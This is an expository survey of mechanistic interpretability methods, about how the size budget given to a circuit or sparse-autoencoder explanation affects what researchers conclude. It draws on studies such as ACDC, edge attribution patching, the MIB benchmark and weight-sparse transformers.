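# How the Size Budget Given to an Explanation Shapes What Interpretability Concludes

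## Explanations of neural networks and the ways they are limited in size

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. A full listing of those computations would run to millions of numbers, so researchers look for a smaller description that still accounts for the behaviour, such as the few parts that a task depends on or a dictionary of the concepts that a layer represents. They often control the size of this description by setting one or two numbers, and different settings can yield different accounts of the same network.

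### What is inside a network

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and revises that list at each layer. The numbers a network computes on a particular input are its activations, which change with every input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million weights that researchers still study, has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream, the running list that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this stream as the sum of the token's starting values and whatever each earlier part of the network has added.

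Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks do the adding. Attention heads mostly carry information from one token to another, while MLP blocks transform the information at a single token. Each head or block is a component, meaning a part that a researcher can keep or remove as a unit. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, though a researcher can also treat single neurons as components.

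A feature is a property of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as the text being in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. A direction is a fixed pattern across all 768 numbers, and the pattern's strength on a given input measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues consider this view a useful approximation that fails for some representations.

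A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share one number, *h*. The first feature adds 1 to *h* and the second subtracts 1, so a value of +1 or −1 shows which one is present. The scheme fails only when both occur at once, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither occurs. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in ten thousand. What an analyst finds in *h* also depends partly on the tool. A purely linear readout never accounts for more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the two are, while a readout that cuts off negative values comes close to all of it.

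### Testing what a component does

Ablation replaces a component's activity with zero, its average or another uninformative value, to see what depends on it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and studied how one of them matches a string's closing quotation mark, single or double, to its opening one. When they fixed every part of the network outside a set of 12 small parts at its average activation, the network still did the task almost perfectly. Across their tasks, ablating only the few parts inside such a set severely impaired performance.

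Activation patching replaces an activation in a model with its value from a different input. For example, a competent model completes "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". A researcher can run the model on the same sentence with the names swapped, copy one attention head's activation from that run into the original run, and check whether the model's preference moves towards "Tom". If it does, that head was carrying information about which name to produce. Completing such sentences is called indirect object identification, and it is the standard test case for GPT-2 Small.

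Patching also gives a way to score an explanation. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network does, as measured by a stated test. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, keeps *k* connections between components at their normal values and patches all the others with values from the name-swapped sentence. With *Y* as the margin by which the model favours the right name over the wrong one, the faithfulness of the kept part is

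$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

A score of 0 means that the kept connections do no better than the fully swapped run, and 1 means that they recover the whole margin. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a different test, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities diverge from the model's. All such scores compare only outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness and separates it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps inside the network. Researchers want explanatory faithfulness but can usually measure only behavioural faithfulness.

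### Four kinds of explanation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. Its size is the number of components (nodes) or connections (edges) it contains. Sizes from different papers are comparable only if the papers define nodes and edges the same way. Elimadi treats whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, which gives GPT-2 Small 32,491 edges, and the circuits in that paper have thousands of edges. Gao and colleagues count every nonzero weight as an edge, and their circuit for closing strings has nine edges.

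A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the encoder, the decoder and the main terms of the loss as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{enc}x + b^{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{dec}f(x) + b^{dec}$$

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$$

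Here *x* is the activation vector, and each component of *f(x)* is the value of one latent, an entry in the dictionary. The function σ sets most latents to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of those that remain. The first term of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many latents, and λ sets their relative weight. An SAE has two sizes, which affect the findings differently. Its dictionary width is the total number of latents, and its active count, or L0, is the average number that are non-zero on one input.

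A probe, an older tool, is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of predicting parts of speech from the internal state of a network that classifies sentiment. Size here means the probe's flexibility, since a probe may be a linear classifier or a network with its own layers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues place probe success near the bottom of their six-level scale for grading claims about features.

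An alignment map translates a network's hidden states into the variables of a proposed algorithm. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by first adding two of them. The map has to identify where that intermediate sum is represented in the hidden state. A researcher can then overwrite the sum and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the general requirement that interventions on the network correspond systematically to interventions on the algorithm. The size of a map is its flexibility, which ranges from a simple assignment of neurons to variables up to an arbitrary nonlinear function.

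### Three ways to set a budget

An explanation budget is any limit on the size or flexibility of an explanation that is set by the researcher rather than by the network. It comes in three forms. A hard cap fixes the number of items, as in a TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and zeroes the rest. A size penalty, like the λ above, raises the training loss for larger explanations. With a fidelity target, the researcher fixes the acceptable error and looks for the smallest explanation that meets it. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, raises the number of edges in steps of 10,000 to find the smallest circuit that recovers at least 80% of the original performance.

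The mathematics is older than interpretability. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) sets out all three for the problem of approximating a signal *x* by a weighted sum *Dα* of dictionary entries, with the sum of the absolute weights, ‖α‖₁, as the measure of size:

$$\text{cap:}\quad \min_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ \|\alpha\|_1 \le \mu$$

$$\text{price:}\quad \min_\alpha \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

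$$\text{target:}\quad \min_\alpha \|\alpha\|_1 \ \text{ subject to } \ \|x - D\alpha\|_2^2 \le \varepsilon$$

For this problem, capping the size, penalizing the size and setting a target error are essentially equivalent. Every solution under a cap is also a solution under some penalty, and a similar link holds between penalties and targets. *PARNES* (2009), a paper on recovering sparse signals, describes the single curve that the capped and targeted problems share, on which the error falls steadily as the permitted size grows. A cap picks a point on the curve by its size, a target picks one by its error, and a penalty picks the point beyond which extra size would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error.

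A researcher with a cap need not stop where a researcher with a target would. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* notes that no direct formula converts λ into μ, so a researcher cannot simply choose the same budget in another form. An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an empty circuit has an error of 1.00. For behaviour A, the best circuits of one to seven components have errors of 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. For behaviour B, they have errors of 0.80, 0.62, 0.46, 0.32, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.04, and an eighth component would remove only 0.02 more.

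| Budget | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Cap: 2 components | 2 components, error 0.30 | 2 components, error 0.62 |
| Price: 0.05 per component | 4 components, error 0.14 | 7 components, error 0.04 |
| Target: error of 0.10 or less | 5 components, error 0.10 | 6 components, error 0.10 |

With a cap on size, the behaviours have circuits of equal size and differ only in error. With a target for error, the difference appears in circuit size instead, and looks slight. With a penalty on size, B's circuit is both larger and more accurate. None of the three researchers has made a mistake, but a statement such as "this behaviour uses two components" would be true only under the cap.

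A cap on size and a penalty on size are not always equivalent. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, points out that where the trade-off curve between size and error is not convex, some points on it cannot be reached with any fixed penalty. Circuits can easily produce such a curve. If one attention head writes a signal that only a second head reads, keeping either alone might lower the error from 1.00 to 0.90, while keeping both might lower it to 0.20. A cap of one component returns a single head, but no penalty does, because any penalty low enough to make the first head worth keeping makes the second worth keeping too. In SAEs, a penalty on the size of the latents' values also shrinks the values of the latents that stay active, which Barez and colleagues give as one reason for using a hard cap.

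The choice of faithfulness target can even decide which of two networks looks simpler. Elimadi compared two copies of GPT-2 Small, one given further ordinary training and the other adversarial training (training to withstand deliberately disturbed inputs). The ordinary model needed fewer edges than the adversarial one to reach 70% faithfulness (512 against 1,000) but more to reach 95% (16,000 against 2,000). The models tie at 85%, the lowest faithfulness Elimadi accepts for a circuit. That cut-off is sensible, but choosing it also sets a budget.

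### What the budget is not

The size budget limits the explanation, not the compute used to find it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to search for circuits, separately reports faithfulness, the number of edges, and the number of model runs used in the search. A longer search may find a better circuit of the same size.

The sparsity of a network is separate from the size budget for explaining it. In their sparsest models, Gao and colleagues forced all but about one weight in a thousand to be zero during training. At any given target loss, a weight-sparse model needed circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model of similar ability. The two models differed in the network being explained, not in the budget.

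The measured faithfulness of an explanation also depends on the examples used to find and test it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) holds circuits at 5% of GPT-2's edges and varies the sentences. On its basic two-person sentences, the circuit found from those sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07, while a circuit of the same size found from a different variant of the task had 0.42. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), when only one example is used, faithfulness can fall as edges are added, because a poor circuit may happen to agree with the model on that example. A researcher could mistake this drop, which comes from having too little data, for an effect of circuit size.

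### The two extremes

Without a size budget, a researcher could offer the whole network as the explanation. Its faithfulness would be exactly 1. The explanation of why GPT-2 produced "Anna" would be that its 124 million weights, multiplied and added in a particular order, gave "Anna" the highest score, which is true but uninformative. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point about alignment maps. A network already counts as a causal model of itself, so without a demand for simplicity there is little reason to look for another. The simplest possible explanation is the empty circuit, which scores exactly 0 on Elimadi's scale.

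Useful explanations lie between these two extremes, and where each one falls depends partly on how its size is measured. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measured explanations of GPT-2's activations by the number of bits needed to transmit them. The raw activations take 5,376 bits per token. An ordinary SAE with 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active, takes 1,405 but captures only 93% of the variance. They also considered a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible input, which amounts to a lookup table. Only one latent is ever active, but the dictionary is so large that identifying that latent takes many bits. The paper reports 13,993 bits, while its stated formula gives about 2,000. By either figure, the explanation with the fewest active latents is longer than the ordinary SAE's. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*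 (2026) adds that an explanation's complexity depends on what its reader already understands, so no count of bits or edges can fully determine it.

Every explanation therefore has a size budget, even when nobody states one. Which findings change when the budget changes? Can comparing explanations across several budgets reveal structure in a network that is not visible under any single budget? When should we believe a conclusion that holds at one size but fails at another?

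## How many components a circuit search may keep

Researchers usually control a circuit's size indirectly, through a setting in the program that searches for it. The setting sometimes affects the size in ways they did not intend.

### Where the limit enters the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the best-known search programs, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. At each component it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the signal on an edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If *G* is the full network, *H* is what remains of it so far and *H*<sub>new</sub> is *H* without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

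$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how far the reduced network's next-token probabilities are from the full network's. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and the search keeps an edge only if removing it would raise this divergence by at least τ.

Because ACDC applies the threshold τ to one edge at a time, many small increases in divergence can add up. Conmy and colleagues ran it on a small model with 1,377 edges that fills in variable names in Python documentation. With τ = 0.095, ACDC kept 34 edges and the divergence reached 1.2, although the 1,343 deleted edges had each added less than 0.001 on average. The full model favoured the right variable name, but this circuit on average favoured a wrong one. With τ = 0.005, ACDC kept 258 edges, the divergence was 0.33, and the circuit favoured the right name.

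The threshold also affects which kinds of component the search finds. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine attention heads, all among the 26 that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It contained none of the "negative" heads, which make the right name less likely. A threshold of 0.00398 gave a circuit of 443 edges that included negative heads, as well as heads missing from the hand-made circuit. Someone who ran only the first search could easily conclude that nothing in GPT-2 works against the right answer.

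Lowering τ does not fix every omission. Suppose either of two heads is enough to trigger a later component. Removing one changes nothing, so ACDC discards it, and the other then appears necessary. Conmy and colleagues built a toy network of this kind, and ACDC found only one of the two inputs.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) proposed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. The score of an edge *e* is

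$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Each edge's score is the change in its signal between the clean and corrupted prompts, multiplied by the sensitivity of the performance measure *L* to that signal. The researcher sets a hard cap of *k* edges and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. The scores do not depend on *k*, so the top 10 edges are always among the top 40. But the scores are only rough estimates of the true patching effects. On the Python documentation task they explained 27% of the variance in those effects, so the search can easily keep or drop the wrong edge.

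A circuit search can also set a target fidelity score and let that determine how many edges to keep. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes sorting edges by attribution, then using binary search to find the fewest top-ranked edges that reach the desired score. A smaller set that doesn't follow the ranking may also reach it, and binary search is reliable only if performance rises steadily as edges are added.

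Comparing these methods fairly requires circuits of equal size, which τ does not guarantee. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) solves this by recording the order in which ACDC deletes edges and taking the circuit at the required size. Matching sizes can change which method looks better. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall. But when *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while those from a refined version of EAP kept 2–15%.

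Unlike ACDC, greedy addition starts with an empty circuit and adds components in order of their individual effects. It stops when the circuit reproduces a chosen share of a total effect, which may be the whole model's behaviour or only what a preselected group of candidate components can achieve.

### One search with 12 candidates and with 40

In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) studied why code models tend to write Python when nobody specifies a language. They used greedy addition to test whether a small group of components carries this preference. They compared Python with Rust, C# and PHP in five open base models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters and in the instruction-tuned version of each. Pairing each model with each of the three languages gives 15 settings for the base models and 15 for the tuned ones.

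The prompts come in pairs. Both contain the same short function, but one ends with a tag naming Python and the other with a tag naming the target language. The model must then begin a function in the tagged language. The preference on a prompt is the total probability of tokens typical of the target language minus the total for tokens typical of Python. It ranges from −1 (certain to write Python) to 1 (certain to write the target language).

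The search has five steps:

1. On the target-language prompt, replace each attention head and MLP block in turn with its average activation, and rank the components by how far the preference falls.
2. Keep the top *k* components as candidates, with *k* = 12 or *k* = 40.
3. Copy each candidate's activation from the target-language run into the Python run and record the shift in preference. Add candidates in order of this shift until the set reaches 90% of the effect of all *k* together.
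4. Compare the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size, using a Welch t-test for the difference between two averages.
5. Correct for running the test in many settings with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which here limits the expected share of false positives among the positive results to 5%.

Kumar and colleagues call a circuit specific if it passes this test and shifts the preference towards the target language. They also tried steering, which adds the average difference between the target-language and Python activations while the model processes a Python prompt. They used steering strengths from 1 to 8.

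| Result | Base models, *k* = 12 | Base models, *k* = 40 | Tuned models, *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific circuit | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Significant shift towards Python instead | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Patching makes the Python prompt favour the target language | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Steering makes a target-language token the most likely | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

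An earlier version of the study used only base models and 12 candidates. It concluded that the preference was mostly not localised and that steering never worked. With 40 candidates, both conclusions look too strong.

The count of six is weak evidence on its own. Five settings changed from not specific to specific and none changed back, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way one time in 16. The individual circuits are more informative. The last column of the table below gives each circuit's shift divided by the gap in preference between the two prompts of a pair.

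| Specific at *k* = 40 | Shift at *k* = 12 | Shift at *k* = 40 | Components returned at *k* = 40 | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, Rust | +0.066 | +0.066 | 1 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, C# | −0.019 | +0.612 | 39 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, C# | +0.005 | +0.023 | 2 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, PHP | −0.006 | +0.049 | 2 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, PHP | −0.011 | +1.250 | 4 | 71% |
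| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, C# | −0.030 | +0.018 | 1 | 1% |

Only CodeLlama with Rust is specific at both budgets. Four of the six circuits beat random sets but account for almost none of the preference, and another has 39 components. Only the Qwen circuit for PHP is both small and responsible for most of the effect.

Steering succeeded in four of these six settings and in two others that had no specific circuit. Most of the successes needed a strength of 2 or more, and strong steering often damaged the output. In Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, steering towards C# at strength 4 put 126 pieces of C# syntax into control prompts that should have had none. A larger set of components can also apply a larger total push, so better steering at a budget of 40 does not prove that the search chose better components.

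### Search budget and returned size

The search budget of 40 in this study limits how many components the search may consider, and the returned circuit can be smaller. Of the 15 base-model searches with 40 candidates, four returned a single component and four returned all 40.

Five of the six specific circuits have four components or fewer, which would fit within a budget of 12. The smaller search still missed four of them, so their size cannot be the reason. One possible reason is that the right components ranked below twelfth in step 2, which ranks components by how much damage removing them does on one prompt. Step 3 uses the effect of copying them into another prompt, and a component can score low on the first measure but high on the second. The other possible reason is the stopping rule, since 90% of the effect of 12 candidates is a different target from 90% of the effect of 40.

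A paper that reports only a budget of 12 leaves out an important detail, which is how many components the search returned. A search that returns two has found a small set that reproduces most of what the candidates can do, while one that returns all 12 has not narrowed them down, even if the result is significant. For the tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Rust, the search returned all 12 candidates, which together produced a shift of +1.27, the largest in the study.

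### Significant results in the wrong direction

Five circuits had a significant effect in the wrong direction, and all five came from searches that returned every candidate. In one case, Kumar and colleagues copied activations from a C# prompt into a Python prompt in CodeLlama, and the model became more confident in Python, by about 0.4. Because the search didn't narrow down the candidates, this result is weak evidence for a specific circuit that protects Python.

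Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the layers the activations came from. In CodeLlama, copying early-layer activations did almost nothing, while copying activations from middle and late layers pushed the model towards Python, whichever language they came from. A late activation reflects the model's state partway through a function in the other language. Placing it directly after a Python tag creates a combination the model never produces by itself, and the model falls back on the most likely continuation, which is Python. The individual shifts of the 40 candidates add up to −0.46 for Rust, −0.43 for C# and −0.46 for PHP. The search kept one early MLP block and dropped the harmful late ones for Rust and PHP, but it kept every candidate for C#.

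The 90% rule may add to the problem. If copying the candidates together has a negative effect, 90% of that effect is also negative, so a single component with a slightly positive shift already exceeds it. A one-component circuit could then be a product of the stopping rule. Not every failed search produces a shift in the wrong direction, however. Nine of the 15 searches on tuned models returned all 12 candidates, and only one of those nine gave a significant shift towards Python.

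### What a random control can rule out

A size-matched random control is a randomly chosen set with the same number of components as the circuit. Without one, a researcher could mistake the effect of copying any 40 activations for the effect of copying these particular 40. The comparison is fairly easy to pass, since even the circuits that recover only 1% of the gap pass it.

The makeup of the random sets also matters. Most of the components in Kumar and colleagues' circuits are MLP blocks, but attention heads far outnumber MLP blocks in these models, so a set drawn evenly from all components would consist mostly of heads. If an MLP block typically has a larger effect than a head, a circuit of MLP blocks could beat such sets even if it had nothing to do with programming languages. Matching the random sets to the circuit by component type as well as number would rule this out.

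*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a circuit with random circuits that can be larger than it, each built from complete paths between input and output. The hand-made circuit for name completion in GPT-2 Small was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is much stronger evidence than beating random circuits of equal size. The circuit was still not minimal, because the researchers could delete about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness.

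Pooling circuits of different sizes can reverse the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) ran 15,840 combinations of reasonable analysis settings on the same task and turned each circuit into a short claim, such as "early layers, distributed". Two circuits from different settings gave different claims 73% of the time, against 68% for random circuits, which makes the real circuits look less stable than chance. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches every component in GPT-2 Small, so large random circuits all give the same claim. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, real circuits gave different claims 27% of the time and random ones 42%.

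### The effect of the prompts

Kumar and colleagues tested only two budgets, so their results cannot show whether the number of specific circuits levels off at six or would reach ten with 80 candidates. They used one random seed throughout, and their 64 prompt pairs come from four hand-written templates, such as adding two numbers.

The prompts mattered even more than the budget. When the researchers replaced them with 128 pairs of naturally occurring programs from the XLCoST collection, the gap in preference between the two languages fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01. The gap shrank because the new prompts stopped at points where the next token had little to do with the choice of language, not because the models had lost their preference. None of the ten XLCoST settings gave a specific circuit, but there was almost no effect left to localise.

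The tags in the hand-written prompts are another problem, because a prompt that ends with "language: python" measures how firmly the model follows an instruction, which is not quite the same as its default choice of language. On ten instructions without a tag, the models leaned towards Python in 12 of 15 settings, by between 0.01 and 0.39. The circuits in this study may therefore have more to do with following tags than with a default towards Python.

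### Scoring a method over many sizes

Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting localisation as a curve over budgets. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use such curves to compare circuit searches. They score the faithfulness *f* of a circuit *C* in the same way as Elimadi, so that 0 matches the fully ablated network and 1 matches the full model's margin. They measure *f* at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%, and combine the results into two scores:

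$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

*k* is the proportion of edges in the circuit. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower when circuits match the model more closely, and 0 is a perfect match. Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest scores for CPR, but those with the largest absolute scores for CMD, which include edges that work against the answer. The same size limit therefore gives different circuits depending on the goal. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, the best attribution method had a CPR of 1.85, so its circuits had on average nearly twice the margin of the full model.

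To compare circuits made of different parts, the benchmark uses a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

*N*<sub>u</sub> is the set of neurons in component *u*, and *N*<sub>C</sub> is the set of neurons in the circuit. Keeping a whole component counts as much toward the size budget as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping a tenth of its neurons counts a tenth as much.

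The next table gives CMD for several methods. Its last column comes from a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a method ranks a random edge in that circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | Known circuit |
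|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Attribution by node | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

EAP with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs, did best overall. Exact patching sometimes did worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because exact patching took so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. Node-based methods did poorly, probably because each node uses up so many edges of the budget. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) adds that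 CMD can give a method a worse score for correctly finding components that work against the answer, because including them lowers *f*.

These averages give little weight to small circuits. With the benchmark's ten sizes and its method of integration, circuits with at least 20% of the edges carry 85% of the weight, and those with 5% or less carry about 7%. A method could recover nothing up to 5%, recover everything from 10% onwards, and still get a CMD of about 0.07. In GPT-2 Small, 5% is more than 1,600 edges, while one of ACDC's published circuits has 68. A method that recovered nothing at any size up to half the network would get 0.75, the same as the random score. CMD is useful for ranking methods, but the values of *f* for small *k* are more informative about whether a small circuit exists.

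### When a failed search shows that a behaviour is distributed

A behaviour is distributed if many components produce it together and no small group produces it alone. Inferring this from a search with 12 candidates that finds nothing requires several assumptions, and the studies above give reasons to doubt each of them.

One assumption is that the search would have found a small circuit if one existed. With 12 candidates, greedy addition tries at most 12 of the 4,095 possible sets. With 40 candidates, it tries at most 40 of about a trillion. Even in the benchmark's model with a known circuit, the best method in the table ranked edges correctly only 73% of the time.

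The test must also be able to give a positive result. The XLCoST prompts could not produce one, because the preference was almost absent from them. Kumar and colleagues had a similar problem when they steered CodeLlama with 12 components and removed them one at a time. Their prompts named the requested language, and the model scored perfectly without any steering. Its perfect scores after each removal therefore don't show that the steering effect is spread across the components.

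The size of a circuit also depends on the choice of parts. A behaviour that involves many attention heads might depend on only a few neurons, or on one direction in the residual stream. Kumar and colleagues searched only whole heads and MLP blocks. MIB's circuits mostly use the same units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes these units as much larger than the neurons it studies.

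The absence of a small circuit doesn't have to mean that the work is spread out, because several small groups of components may each be able to do the job alone, so that removing any one of them has little effect. Whether a circuit is labelled distributed or sparse can also depend on the analysis. For one behaviour in one model, 49% of Mahale's 7,561 settings that produced a claim led to the label "distributed" and 38% to "sparse". The ablation method and the choice of corrupted prompts together accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, while the faithfulness threshold accounted for only 4%.

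Before calling a behaviour distributed, a researcher could plant a small circuit in a similar model and check that the same search finds it with the same budget. They could then raise the number of candidates until the result stops changing, and repeat the search with smaller parts. They should also look for positive evidence of spread, such as faithfulness that rises gradually with size under several search methods, and check for groups of components that can replace one another. Without such evidence, a failed search with 12 candidates supports the narrower claim that greedy addition, applied to the 12 components with the largest ablation effects, did not produce a circuit that beat random sets on these prompts.

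## Whether the smallest working circuit is the one the model uses

A search over 12 candidates can miss a circuit that a search over 40 would find. A search can also fail by returning a small circuit that performs the task well but not in the way the model does.

The usual argument for small circuits starts from sufficiency, meaning that a set of components can do the task while everything else is ablated. Any component a researcher can remove from the set without loss of performance was irrelevant. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains the least irrelevant material, so it shows the mechanism.

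Each step relies on an assumption. The sufficiency test runs on a heavily altered network, where a set of components may work for reasons that don't hold in the intact one. A component that the circuit can do without may still contribute to the model's computation. And a circuit can give the right answers on the test prompts but compute them differently from the model.

### The case for small circuits

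The best evidence for the argument comes from the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons. Each node in their circuits is just one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads or writes a single residual channel.

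They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to predict whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable name, which depends on whether an earlier line made the variable a set or a string.

To find a circuit, they attach an adjustable number τ<sub>i</sub> to every node *i*. The pruned network keeps the node if τ<sub>i</sub> is positive and otherwise replaces its activation *x*<sub>i</sub> with the average over the training data:

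$$x_i \mapsto m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the τ<sub>i</sub> to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. After training, a binary search finds the number of nodes at which the task loss is 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. The method combines a size penalty with a fidelity target. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to tune the settings.

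This search produced the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and ordinary ("dense") models. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, small enough to describe in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second to the end of the string, where the type determines the closing mark. Only 41 edges connect these parts to the whole network, so few hidden connections are possible.

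The circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, since ablating them severely harms the model's performance. One of them also led to a prediction about the full model. This circuit chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context. If the full model does the same, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model treat a nested list as flat. The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss on the pruning prompts, because it comes from the full model on inputs that were not used in the search.

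The team does not claim that its circuits are fully faithful. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on another random input rather than with its average. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026) posted a replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them in nearly the same way as Gao and colleagues. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two tasks, and two of the three did on the third task. Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly counted edges. Counting nodes is a useful check because a sparse model has fewer edges per node whether or not its computations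 are simpler.

Drori found that pruning can produce a circuit for a task the model doesn't do. On the real task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" after a girl's name. Drori changed the right answers to "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. Without changing the model's weights, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for the real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss.

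Drori notes that the difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but a researcher who finds a 30-node circuit for an unfamiliar behaviour has no 10-node circuit to compare it with. Choosing which nodes to delete is a kind of training. Even with only 1,000 nodes, there are about 10<sup>57</sup> ways to keep 30, and gradient descent is good at finding the few that happen to work.

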